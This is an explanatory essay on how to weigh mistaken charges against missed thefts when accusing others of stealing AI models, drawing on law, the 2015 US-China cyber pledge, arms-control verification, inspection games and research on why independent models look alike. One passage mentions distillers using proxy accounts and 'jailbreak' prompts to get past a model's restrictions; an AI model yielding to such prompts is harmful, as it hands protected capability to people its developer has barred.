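# The cost of false accusations when AI model theft is hard to verify

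## What a charge of AI model theft alleges

A charge of AI model theft is a claim that a company or a state obtained someone else's AI model, or the means of building one, without permission. Companies accuse competitors, and governments accuse other governments. Outsiders find these charges hard to check because the accused usually keeps its model and training records private, the accuser often keeps its evidence private, and models built independently can still resemble each other. Anyone who suspects a theft therefore has to decide how much evidence to gather before making an accusation, because a false accusation also does damage.

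People use the word "theft" for several quite different acts, and how much evidence is enough depends partly on which one the accuser is alleging. Distinguishing these acts requires a few terms.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well and does the tasks its developer wants. This takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled work. Copying the file that stores the finished weights takes almost none, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it without asking anyone.

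Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Customers send questions, or prompts, and get answers back without having access to the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt, usually under a licence that sets conditions, such as crediting the original. The most common way to adapt one is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only a little, so the derived model tends to stay numerically close to its parent.

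In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that in the original technique, the student usually learned from the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible answers. People now also use the word more loosely, for sending a strong model many prompts and training on the answers, or for having the strong model grade a weaker one's work during training. The distiller never sees the teacher's weights, and the student's weights need not resemble them.

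Distillation is also common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Only some distillation gives anyone grounds for complaint, because a developer may be distilling its own large model into a cheaper one, or a competitor's model with permission, rather than a competitor's model against the terms of service.

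### Four acts that go by the name of theft

The simplest case is weight theft. An intruder breaks into a developer's network and copies the file containing the model's weights, or an employee takes a copy, and the thief then has the model itself.

An intruder or employee can also take source code, training recipes or research notes. The thief still has to train a model, perhaps at great expense, but skips much of the trial and error. Training from the same recipe with a different random start and different data produces different weights, so the finished model may show no sign of where the recipe came from. Rivals also arrive at the same methods independently or read about them in published papers.

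A charge of model theft can also allege distillation through fraudulent accounts, in which a company that the developer has barred, or expects to bar, signs up under false names and collects outputs in bulk. American developers accused several Chinese laboratories of this in 2026.

The last case is the use of an open-weight model in breach of its licence. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it, and claims it built the result from scratch. The download is lawful, but the company does wrong by failing to credit the original model or by breaking a condition of the licence.

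Each act leaves its own evidence:

| Allegation | Evidence on the accuser's side | Evidence in the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Intrusion traces: odd logins, large outgoing transfers, an insider's downloads | Near-identical weights, if anyone can inspect them; similar outputs |
| Stolen code or methods | Intrusion traces; copies of files on a suspect's devices | Often nothing; at most similar design choices |
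| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Account logs: sign-up details, payments, network addresses, patterns of prompts | Similar outputs |
| Open-weight model used against its licence | Usually nothing, since downloading is open to all | Similar weights; similar outputs |

Similar outputs appear in three of the four rows, and also when no one has done anything wrong, so an accuser cannot use them alone to establish which act took place, or whether any did. Each side holds some of the stronger evidence. The accuser has the account logs and intrusion traces, but may not want to publish them because they can reveal customers' data or show future intruders what to avoid. The accused has the suspect model's weights, and has commercial reasons to keep them private even if innocent. Anyone can compare the weights of two open-weight models, however, so charges of licence breach are the easiest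 for outsiders to check.

### The dispute over distillation

Whether distillation belongs on this list is disputed. Official usage in the United States leans towards including it, though not uniformly. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by Chinese entities, and the same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

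Sokhansanj argues that calling distillation theft is persuasive but legally unsound, and asks what property the distiller is supposed to have taken. He first rules out copyright, because distillation doesn't copy the developer's software code, which may be copyrighted, and American law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Patents don't fit either, since training on outputs does not by itself copy a patented method, and the leading developers have not claimed that it does.

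Trade secrets are the harder case. The law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer keeps its weights and training methods secret but sells the outputs to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj takes seriously the best reply, which is that a distiller who runs a network of proxy accounts and uses "jailbreak" prompts to get past the model's restrictions may learn far more than an ordinary customer could. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where it let a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes go ahead even though anyone could get a single quote online. Sokhansanj distinguishes that case because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. He concedes that his answer would change if distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning or token-by-token probabilities,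 but says there is no evidence that they are.

The remaining possible basis for a charge of theft is how the model was accessed. Distillation often breaches the developer's terms of service, but treating every such breach as theft would make thieves of many ordinary users. He finds the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, more promising, within limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the statute as addressing whether a person may enter a part of a system, not the purpose for which they use what they find there. A paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers therefore probably doesn't violate the statute, but someone who returns under a false name after the developer has cut them off may well do so. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's credentials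 to get through the login of a public website.

The argument depends mostly on the trade-secret step, which seems sound for ordinary outputs, since an answer that millions of customers could obtain doesn't become a secret because one customer lied to get it. *Compulife* is a real difficulty, though, because the quotes in that case were also public when taken one at a time. The question also hasn't been properly tested. One recent suit pleaded jailbreaking as trade-secret misappropriation, but the parties settled before a court reached the merits, so Sokhansanj's reading is still a prediction about how courts would rule.

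An accusation can also be wrong because it mislabels what happened. An official with excellent account logs might announce that a foreign laboratory "stole" an American model. The logs support a charge of fraudulent access, but not one of weight theft, which is what many listeners will hear. The laboratory can then truthfully deny stealing the weights, and the public has no good way to tell that denial from a false one.

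### What a no-theft pledge would promise

States could make a no-theft pledge, which would commit them not to steal each other's commercial AI technology or support others in stealing it. As of late 2026, no public pledge that names AI models or their weights appears to exist. The nearest precedent is an understanding on commercial cyber-espionage that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015.

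The central sentence of the 2015 agreement between the United States and China, as given in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), commits each government not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial-level talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for issues that might escalate. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same central sentence. It also includes a broader one, which affirms that states should not support the misappropriation of intellectual property for commercial advantage and doesn't mention computers. An employee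 who carries out a hard drive for a foreign government would fall under the broader sentence but probably not the central one.

The promise covered only government-backed theft by computer for a commercial purpose, not spying for national security. In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) noted that China appeared to be accepting this American distinction for the first time. They also reported that some observers worried the deal might not reflect the Chinese military's intentions.

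At first the results looked good. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, found a marked decline in successful break-ins by groups the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It examined 262 break-ins by 72 such groups since early 2013. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, put the fall at 90% over two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its word.

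But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. It also saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the deal. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, added explanations that FireEye had left out. The hackers might have become better at hiding from FireEye or more selective about targets, or the targets might have improved their defences. He argued that showing the pledge was working would require evidence about whether the espionage was helping Chinese companies against their competitors, which a count of intrusions could not provide.

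The American government later said that China had broken the promise. Asked in November 2018 whether China was in violation, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, answered "We think they are", according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. He added that the matter was not black and white and that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the deal. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that the accusation had no factual basis. A month later American prosecutors indicted two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, for allegedly working in association with China's Ministry of State Security to hack companies that store and manage other firms' data. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the alleged conduct violated the 2015 commitment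 and reminded his audience that the law presumes the defendants innocent.

Even if every intrusion in that indictment took place, China breached the pledge only if its government conducted or knowingly supported the hacking, and did so to give companies an advantage. As evidence of that motive, Rosenstein pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had picked out for promotion. This evidence is not very strong, because industries that a state wants to promote are often ones that its military cares about too. Two years earlier, FireEye had often seen groups take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military or commercial ends equally well, and it could not classify the espionage without knowing where the data ended up. It also struggled to tell how far the government was directing any given group, since the 72 groups probably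 included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

Outsiders could count some of the intrusions but had to infer the rest. If they observed fewer break-ins, the reason could be compliance or better concealment. Any that continued could be a breach, permitted spying for security, or the work of contractors acting for themselves. The two governments may have known more, but neither published enough for a third party to tell which explanation was right.

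An AI pledge based on the 2015 one would have the same problems, and the clause about commercial intent would probably cause more trouble than it did then. A leading model's weights are useful both to companies and to armies or intelligence services, so a state that had taken them could nearly always claim a security purpose. The parties would also have to decide separately whether the pledge covers distillation. The 2015 wording would not cover distillation by a private laboratory acting without its government's knowledge, even if it counts as theft.

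### Two errors, and a standard for one of them

An accuser can make two kinds of error. A mistaken charge (a false positive) is an accusation against a party that did not commit the theft, and a missed theft (a false negative) is a real theft that leads to no accusation. The accuser controls the balance between them through its evidentiary threshold, the strength of evidence it requires before it responds in a given way, such as by making a public charge. With the same evidence, a higher threshold means more missed thefts and fewer mistaken charges, so where to set it depends on how much harm each error does.

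States have thought longest about checking each other's promises in arms control, where American officials call sufficient checking "effective verification." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and cancel out the threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) credits a version of this definition to Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms adviser.

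This standard demands less than certainty. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that Nitze told senators the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden none, and that no verification regime could. He said the treaty did ensure that the Soviets could keep a secret force large enough to matter only at great cost and risk. The standard accepted that small violations might escape detection, but required that large ones be detected in time to respond.

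Every part of that test concerns missed violations, as do the usual disputes about it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued against the idea that undetected Soviet cheating would be too small to matter, and claimed that it had often been militarily significant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also treats a failure as a violation that the system did not detect. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. He does find failures in weaker, earlier systems, such as inspections that focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

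The definition does not address mistaken charges. A government that accused the other side of cheating every month would satisfy its literal terms, because it would never miss a violation. In practice, the nuclear treaties since the 1980s gave each side ways to resolve a suspicion before voicing it, including data exchanges, notifications, and on-site inspections. The 2015 understanding provided a hotline and two meetings a year, but no right to inspect.

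## Weighing a missed theft against a mistaken charge

Some arms control scholars considered both missed violations and false accusations. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) called verification effective when a government is likely to accuse a treaty partner that cheats and unlikely to accuse one that complies, balancing the two goals "according to the user's values". His account of how those values enter the decision applies almost unchanged to AI models.

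### The rule for a single suspicion

Suppose a company suspects that a rival has copied its weights, and must either accuse the rival publicly or say nothing. The rival is guilty or innocent, so there are four possible outcomes, and O'Neill gives each a value. Only two differences between those values affect the choice. F, the loss from a mistaken charge, is how much worse off the company is after accusing an innocent rival than after leaving that rival alone. M, the loss from a missed theft, is how much worse off it is after ignoring a thief than after accusing the thief. M excludes any harm the theft would do whether or not the company made the accusation.

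If *p* is the probability of theft, given everything the company knows, then accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F and silence has an expected cost of *p* × M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > F / (F + M).

If a mistaken charge and a missed theft would be equally harmful, the company should accuse once theft is more likely than not. If a mistaken charge would be four times as harmful as a missed theft, the company should wait until it is 80% sure. If a missed theft would be four times as harmful, being 20% sure is enough.

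A test result doesn't give the company *p* directly. It gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that result is if there was a theft than if there was none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies this ratio by the odds of theft before the test. So the company should accuse only if

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (prior odds of innocence).

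Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of stolen models (its detection rate, *d*) and 5% of innocent ones (its false-alarm rate, *a*). Before running it, the company puts the chance of theft at 5%, perhaps because the rival's model improved suddenly after the rival hired one of the company's engineers. In 2,000 such cases, 100 of the models would be stolen, and the test would catch 80 of them. It would also raise alarms for 95 of the 1,900 innocent models. More than half of the 175 alarms would therefore be false, even though the test gives the right result for about 94% of the models.

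| | *a* = 5% | *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from stolen models | 80 | 80 |
| Alarms from innocent models | 95 | 19 |
| Probability of theft after an alarm | 46% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio (*d*/*a*) | 16 | 80 |
| Enough if F = 4M? (needs 80%, a ratio of 76) | No | Yes |
| Enough if M = 4F? (needs 20%, a ratio of 4.75) | Yes | Yes |

An alarm from the better test raises the company's confidence to less than one percentage point above the 80% threshold. If the company had started from a prior of 4%, an alarm would have left it about 77% sure, and it should have kept quiet. Nobody can estimate a prior that precisely in a case like this, so a result this close to the threshold is mainly a reason to look for more evidence.

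Different priors also explain why reasonable people disagree about the same evidence. O'Neill points out that an analyst who already distrusts the other side will accept weak evidence as sufficient, while one who trusts it will hold back, and that both are consistent. In this example, someone who began at 50% would be 94% sure after an alarm from the weaker test, and someone who began at 5% would still think the rival was probably innocent. The two might argue about the test when their disagreement is about the rival. The company also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If it suspected the rival only because the two models gave similar answers, it can't treat a test of those similarities as new evidence.

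### Screening many models

A company might also run the test on every competing model it can reach. If it screens 100 innocent models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.05% per model. Running twenty tests on each of five models creates the same problem, which is easier to overlook because there are only five suspects.

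The prior is also lower when a company screens many models. The 5% in the example was for a rival that the company had some reason to suspect. If only one in a thousand of the models in a general sweep is stolen, an alarm from the 1% test leaves the probability of theft at about 7%. A company can still use a sweep to choose which models to investigate, but it shouldn't announce the result as though it had suspected the flagged model all along.

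### Nuclear targets and weak verification

Nuclear inspectors have had to choose error rates in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons, and its stated objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how a group of technical advisers spent several years turning this phrase into numbers. They decided that they needed figures for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted their 1977 proposals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Its goals therefore took account of false alarms, which Nitze's definition did not.

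The IAEA bases its detection targets on the harm that inspectors want to prevent. Its safeguards glossary now describes a separate plan for each country, with performance targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. The detection time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which the agency puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The probability for a single check can be modest, such as the 50% chance of detecting a gross defect in fresh fuel in one of the glossary's examples.

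An alarm in this system does not amount to an accusation. At plants that handle material as powder or liquid, inspectors compare the amount recorded in the books with the amount measured. They expect a gap because measurements are imprecise, and they test whether ordinary measurement error could explain it.

Cochran argues that at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, ordinary measurement error could account for almost any shortfall. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium, and the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for this kind of plant. That is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Suppose inspectors balanced the books once a year and set the alarm so that a plant that had lost nothing would trigger it 5% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had lost 8 kilograms would trigger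 it about 6% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Cochran concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity from such a plant in about a month without detection. The calculation covers only the annual books, and inspectors also have seals, cameras and more frequent accounting.

Verification is weak when no evidence the accuser can obtain reaches the likelihood ratio needed to justify a charge. Even a test that catches every theft has a ratio of only 1/*a*, where *a* is its false-alarm rate. If one innocent model in twenty looks enough like the accuser's to trip the test, the ratio can't exceed 20. If the prior probability of theft is 5% and a mistaken charge does four times as much harm as a missed theft, the accuser needs a ratio of 76. The test alone could then justify a charge only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.3%.

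Whether verification is too weak to support an accusation therefore depends on how likely theft seemed before the test and how much harm each kind of error would do, as well as on the technology. The same test can be good enough for an accuser with strong grounds for suspicion and useless to one without them. If no test result would justify a charge, raising the threshold for accusing doesn't help. The accuser needs another kind of evidence, or a response that does less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

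### When the suspect can respond

A thief decides whether to steal partly by guessing what the victim will do, so the prior probability of theft is not the fixed number assumed so far. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector chooses how to check and an inspectee chooses whether to break the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors check so rarely that the expected fine is less than the fare, nobody buys a ticket, but if they check everyone, everybody pays and the inspectors cost money without collecting any fines. At the game's equilibrium, inspectors check just often enough for the expected fine to equal the fare, and passengers dodge the fare just often enough for the average fine collected per check to equal the cost of a check. The share of passengers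 who dodge is therefore the cost of a check divided by the fine, and doesn't depend on the fare. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a more general version, in which violations become more common as inspections get more expensive and less common as inspections get better at catching violators.

Avenhaus then allows for false alarms. In the notation used here, the rate of cheating in his game settles at *a*F / (*a*F + *d*M). With F at four times M, the weaker test from the earlier example gives a theft rate of 20%, and the better one gives about 5%. At those theft rates, an alarm from either test leaves the accuser 80% sure that a theft occurred, which is F/(F + M) again. The accuser would always act on alarms more convincing than that, so thieves would hold back, and would ignore less convincing ones, so thieves would steal more. A better test therefore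 reduces theft without making the accuser more certain about the alarms that remain.

The exact figures hold only if thieves know the accuser's test and costs, which is a strong assumption for a secret intrusion into an AI company. The direction of the effect depends only on thieves noticing that stealing has become riskier.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to be accused anyway gains less from honesty. Suppose an accusation does the same damage to a guilty company as to an innocent one, and that a thief keeps the stolen weights after being accused. Theft is then deterred only when (*d* − *a*) times the damage exceeds the value of the weights. With *d* at 80% and *a* at 5%, the damage must be about a third larger than that value. If *a* rises to 30%, the damage must be twice the value. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) makes the related point that both players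 have an interest in avoiding false alarms, so a model that treats them as pure opponents is incomplete.

A thief can also choose a method that is hard to detect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe in their survey of the field how *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) handles this. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector picks the test that does best against the most evasive violation, then decides which false-alarm rate to accept. An accuser that measured *d* on models whose makers weren't hiding anything would overstate it.

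The inspector may do better by announcing its rule in advance. In another version of the game, Avenhaus has the inspector publicly commit to the lowest false-alarm rate that deters cheating, and the inspectee complies. Every alarm is then false, but the inspector must still act on alarms or its threat loses credibility. O'Neill won't assume that governments can do this unless the modeller identifies something that forces them to keep their word, because a sensible government wouldn't accuse a partner it believed to be innocent. His objection seems right for public charges of theft. It has less force if the announced response is a request for training records, which a government can make without believing that the other side did anything wrong.

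There is also an argument for tolerating more false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied a game in which one party sends a message that may be false and a detector sometimes warns the receiver. They proved that detectors built to catch most lies encourage more honesty than detectors built to avoid false alarms. But the receiver did best when the rates of missed lies and false alarms were equal, and in some cases a more accurate detector helped the deceiver.

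### Why better verification can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence. Eugene Rostow, director of the American arms control agency, said in 1981 that it would seek provisions that "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal and built a game to show why.

One government, the Observer, watches another, the Inspectee. The Inspectee knows what it would gain by cheating without being accused. The Observer knows only that the gain is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the Inspectee cheats and the Observer accuses it, the Inspectee loses 1, and if it complies it gets 0 either way. The Observer gets 1 when it leaves an innocent Inspectee alone, 0 when it accuses, rightly or wrongly, and −1 when it misses a violation. F and M are therefore equal, and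 the Observer should accuse when it is more than 50% sure. Its only evidence is an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent", and O'Neill compares a poor indicator with a better one:

| | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if there is none | 20% | 10% |
| How often the Inspectee cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
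| Probability of a violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator is better on both counts, but a "guilty" reading from it leaves the Observer less sure that a violation occurred. With the original indicator, the Inspectee cheats slightly more often than not, and a "guilty" reading has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the odds of a violation from about 1.1 to 1.7. The improved indicator has a likelihood ratio of 7.6, but the Inspectee rarely risks cheating against it, so a "guilty" reading raises the odds from 0.13 to only 1. A violation and a false alarm are then equally likely, and the Observer can't decide between them.

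The government is still better off with the more accurate system. It accuses an innocent Inspectee about 6% of the time, down from 22%, and a guilty one about 47% of the time, up from 32%. Far fewer Inspectees are guilty under this system. If the government chose between the two systems by how confident it felt after an alarm, it would choose the wrong one.

O'Neill chose these numbers to show that the effect can occur, and says the model isn't meant for numerical predictions. The effect also depends on the Inspectee knowing about the improvement. If the Observer switched indicators in secret and the Inspectee kept cheating 53% of the time, the Observer would be about 90% sure of guilt after a "guilty" reading. A company that kept its test for stolen models secret might get convincing alarms but no deterrence. If it published the test, thefts would tend to fall, and an alarm would tend to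 be weaker evidence of theft.

In a second example, a better indicator slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. It improves mainly by giving fewer false alarms, which makes the Observer more cautious about accusing, and the Inspectee takes advantage. The Observer's false-alarm rate falls from about 24% to 10%, and both sides prefer the new indicator. O'Neill also finds that when cheating becomes more burdensome, the Observer should demand more evidence before accusing, because cheating has become less likely. By the same reasoning, an AI company that makes its weights much harder to steal should require stronger evidence before concluding that someone has stolen them.

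### A partner of unknown type

O'Neill's Inspectee always responds to incentives, but some real inspectees may not. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a government, Blue, that polices a limit on the size of nuclear tests without knowing which of three types its partner is. A violator cheats whatever Blue does, a complier never cheats, and a deterrable partner cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Blue chooses how large a test must appear on its instruments before it challenges its partner.

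If the partner is likely enough to be deterrable, Blue should set the threshold just low enough to deter it and accept the resulting false alarms. Otherwise, Blue should ignore deterrence and choose the threshold from the costs and the prior, as in the rule for a single suspicion. A threshold even slightly too high loses all deterrence, so Weissenberger suggests setting it somewhat lower than necessary, though this leads to more mistaken challenges.

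He also asks when Blue would do better not to verify at all. Blue's outcomes range from 0, for an unchallenged violation, to 1, for compliance that it accepts. If there are no determined violators, verifying to deter beats not verifying when the chance that the partner is deterrable exceeds F × *a*. With F at 0.5 and *a* at 5%, any chance above 2.5% is enough. This is a strong argument for checking even a partner one mostly trusts, provided the checks deter violations. Never verifying can be strictly the best policy only if that chance is too small and challenging a violation does nothing to reduce the damage.

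### Which error costs more

That last condition bears on the most common argument for a low threshold in cases of weight theft, which is that nobody can take back a copied file. A thief can make more copies, hide them, and run the model for years. Cochran similarly argues that a state could turn diverted plutonium metal into weapon parts before diplomats had time to stop it, so detection within the agency's goals would come too late. Stolen weights need even less conversion. On this view, M is very large, and an accuser that waits for strong evidence will act too late to prevent the harm.

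But M includes only the losses an accusation would prevent. If the stolen copy cannot be recovered, most of the damage happens whether or not the victim accuses anyone, so the permanence of the loss is a better reason to guard the weights than to accuse someone quickly. An accusation still prevents some losses if it keeps customers from buying the thief's product, leads to sanctions, or discourages the next theft. Distillation through fraudulent accounts may go on for months, so acting early can prevent much of the loss, but the developer can often do that by closing the accounts without publicly naming anyone.

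The argument for a large F is that a mistaken charge can also be hard to take back. An innocent company may lose customers or investors before it can clear itself. A state falsely accused of breaking a no-theft pledge may conclude that keeping it brings no benefit, which matters more when the same two states deal with each other year after year. O'Neill adds that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations hoping to weaken the treaties, so even a sincere mistake can be useful to people who want an agreement to fail. But F falls if the accuser asks privately first, or if the accused can quickly show a neutral inspector how it trained its model.

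The inspection models don't settle how readily a company should accuse, because the threshold depends on the gaps between outcomes rather than their order. O'Neill, Avenhaus and Weissenberger all rank an undetected or unchallenged violation as the inspector's worst outcome, yet the two gaps are equal in O'Neill's first example. The accuser also bears only part of the harm from either error. Much of F falls on the accused and anyone who relied on the pledge, and if the company stays silent about a dangerous stolen model, the public bears some of M. A threshold that suits the company may therefore be too low or too high for everyone else.

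When someone has already copied a model's weights, F, the harm from a mistaken public charge, seems larger in most cases than the harm from a missed theft, because a charge can do its full damage to an innocent party but can undo little of the theft. This is a judgement, and nobody appears to have measured either harm for AI models. An accuser without exact figures can still apply the rule by calculating from its evidence how large F could be before it should not accuse. With a 5% prior and an alarm from the 1% test, it should accuse unless a mistaken charge would do more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a missed theft. With the 5% test, that limit falls to about 0.84 times.

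## Why a model nobody stole can look stolen

The calculations above assumed false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. A real test's rate depends on how often two models look alike when neither developer stole from the other, which happens more than an outsider might expect. Developers train on overlapping data, read the same papers and build on each other's published models, so their models end up with similarities that an accuser could mistake for traces of theft.

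### Separate training, similar groupings

A model turns each sentence or image it processes into a long list of numbers called a representation, and inputs that the model treats as alike get similar lists. Unrelated models use different numbers for the same input, so researchers compare which inputs each model puts close together. If a developer found that a rival's model grouped thousands of sentences just as its own did, the developer might suspect that the rival had copied the weights and then scrambled them to hide the copying.

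Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that separately trained models come to share these groupings as they get more capable. They compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and training goals. For each image, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours two models shared. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, although the language models had learned only from text.

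Huh and colleagues suggest that few internal arrangements work well for many tasks at once, so capable models tend to arrive at similar ones. But the agreement score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak.

The similarity between language and vision models is at least well above chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two unrelated representations of *n* items share, on average, *k*/(*n* − 1) of each item's *k* nearest neighbours. They repeated the language and vision comparison with 1,024 captioned images and ten neighbours per image, so the chance score was about 0.01.

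They also found that other popular measures exaggerate the resemblance between large models. Some scores rise with the length of the lists, even when the data are random. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, so a high score can occur by chance, just as screening many models produces false alarms.

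To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures of overall geometry. For linear CKA, a widely used measure of this kind, the correlation between the score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

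In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the surviving agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models shared more of these links. When they also required the linked items to be equally far apart in both models, the agreement weakened, and under the strictest requirement it barely grew with ability. So independent models tend to place the same items close together, but the distances between those items match much less.

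Researchers still disagree about what this means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. Either way, the resemblance can mislead an accuser, because more similarity than shuffled data would produce shows only that two models learned something in common about the same inputs, which competent models usually do. The accuser needs to know whether the suspect model resembles the accuser's model more than other competent models do.

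Research on embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers, mostly for search, shows more clearly where convergence stops. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that translates one embedding model's lists into another's. They trained it on the first model's lists for a million passages and the second model's lists for a million different passages, so it never had the same passage in both forms and had to rely on the overall shape of the two collections. Depending on the pair of models, 82% to 100% of the translated lists for new passages from the same source were closer to the correct list than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. For many pairs, the program did much worse on medical records.

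Before translation, lists from models with different foundations were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Three models built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, scored between 0.38 and 0.68 with each other without translation, probably because each had kept something of BERT's original numbers. A successful translation is therefore weak evidence of copying, since lists from independent models can also be translated. A match without translation is better evidence of a common ancestor, but that ancestor may be a published model that anyone could use.

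### The same wrong answers

An investigator who can't see inside the suspect model can look for mistakes it shares with the other model. If both repeatedly give the same wrong answers, that looks like evidence that one learned from the other. Shared correct answers are less suspicious because the two models may have reached them independently.

Independent models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They compared every pair among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and every pair among 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, the average pair matched 60% of the time, while random errors would have matched a third of the time. On the second, whose questions mostly had ten options,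 the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random errors.

On the first leaderboard, when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Suppose two of these models both miss 100 questions and choose the same wrong option on 60 of them. If wrong answers were random, at least 60 matches would come up less than once in ten million tries. An accuser could announce that figure in good faith as evidence of theft.

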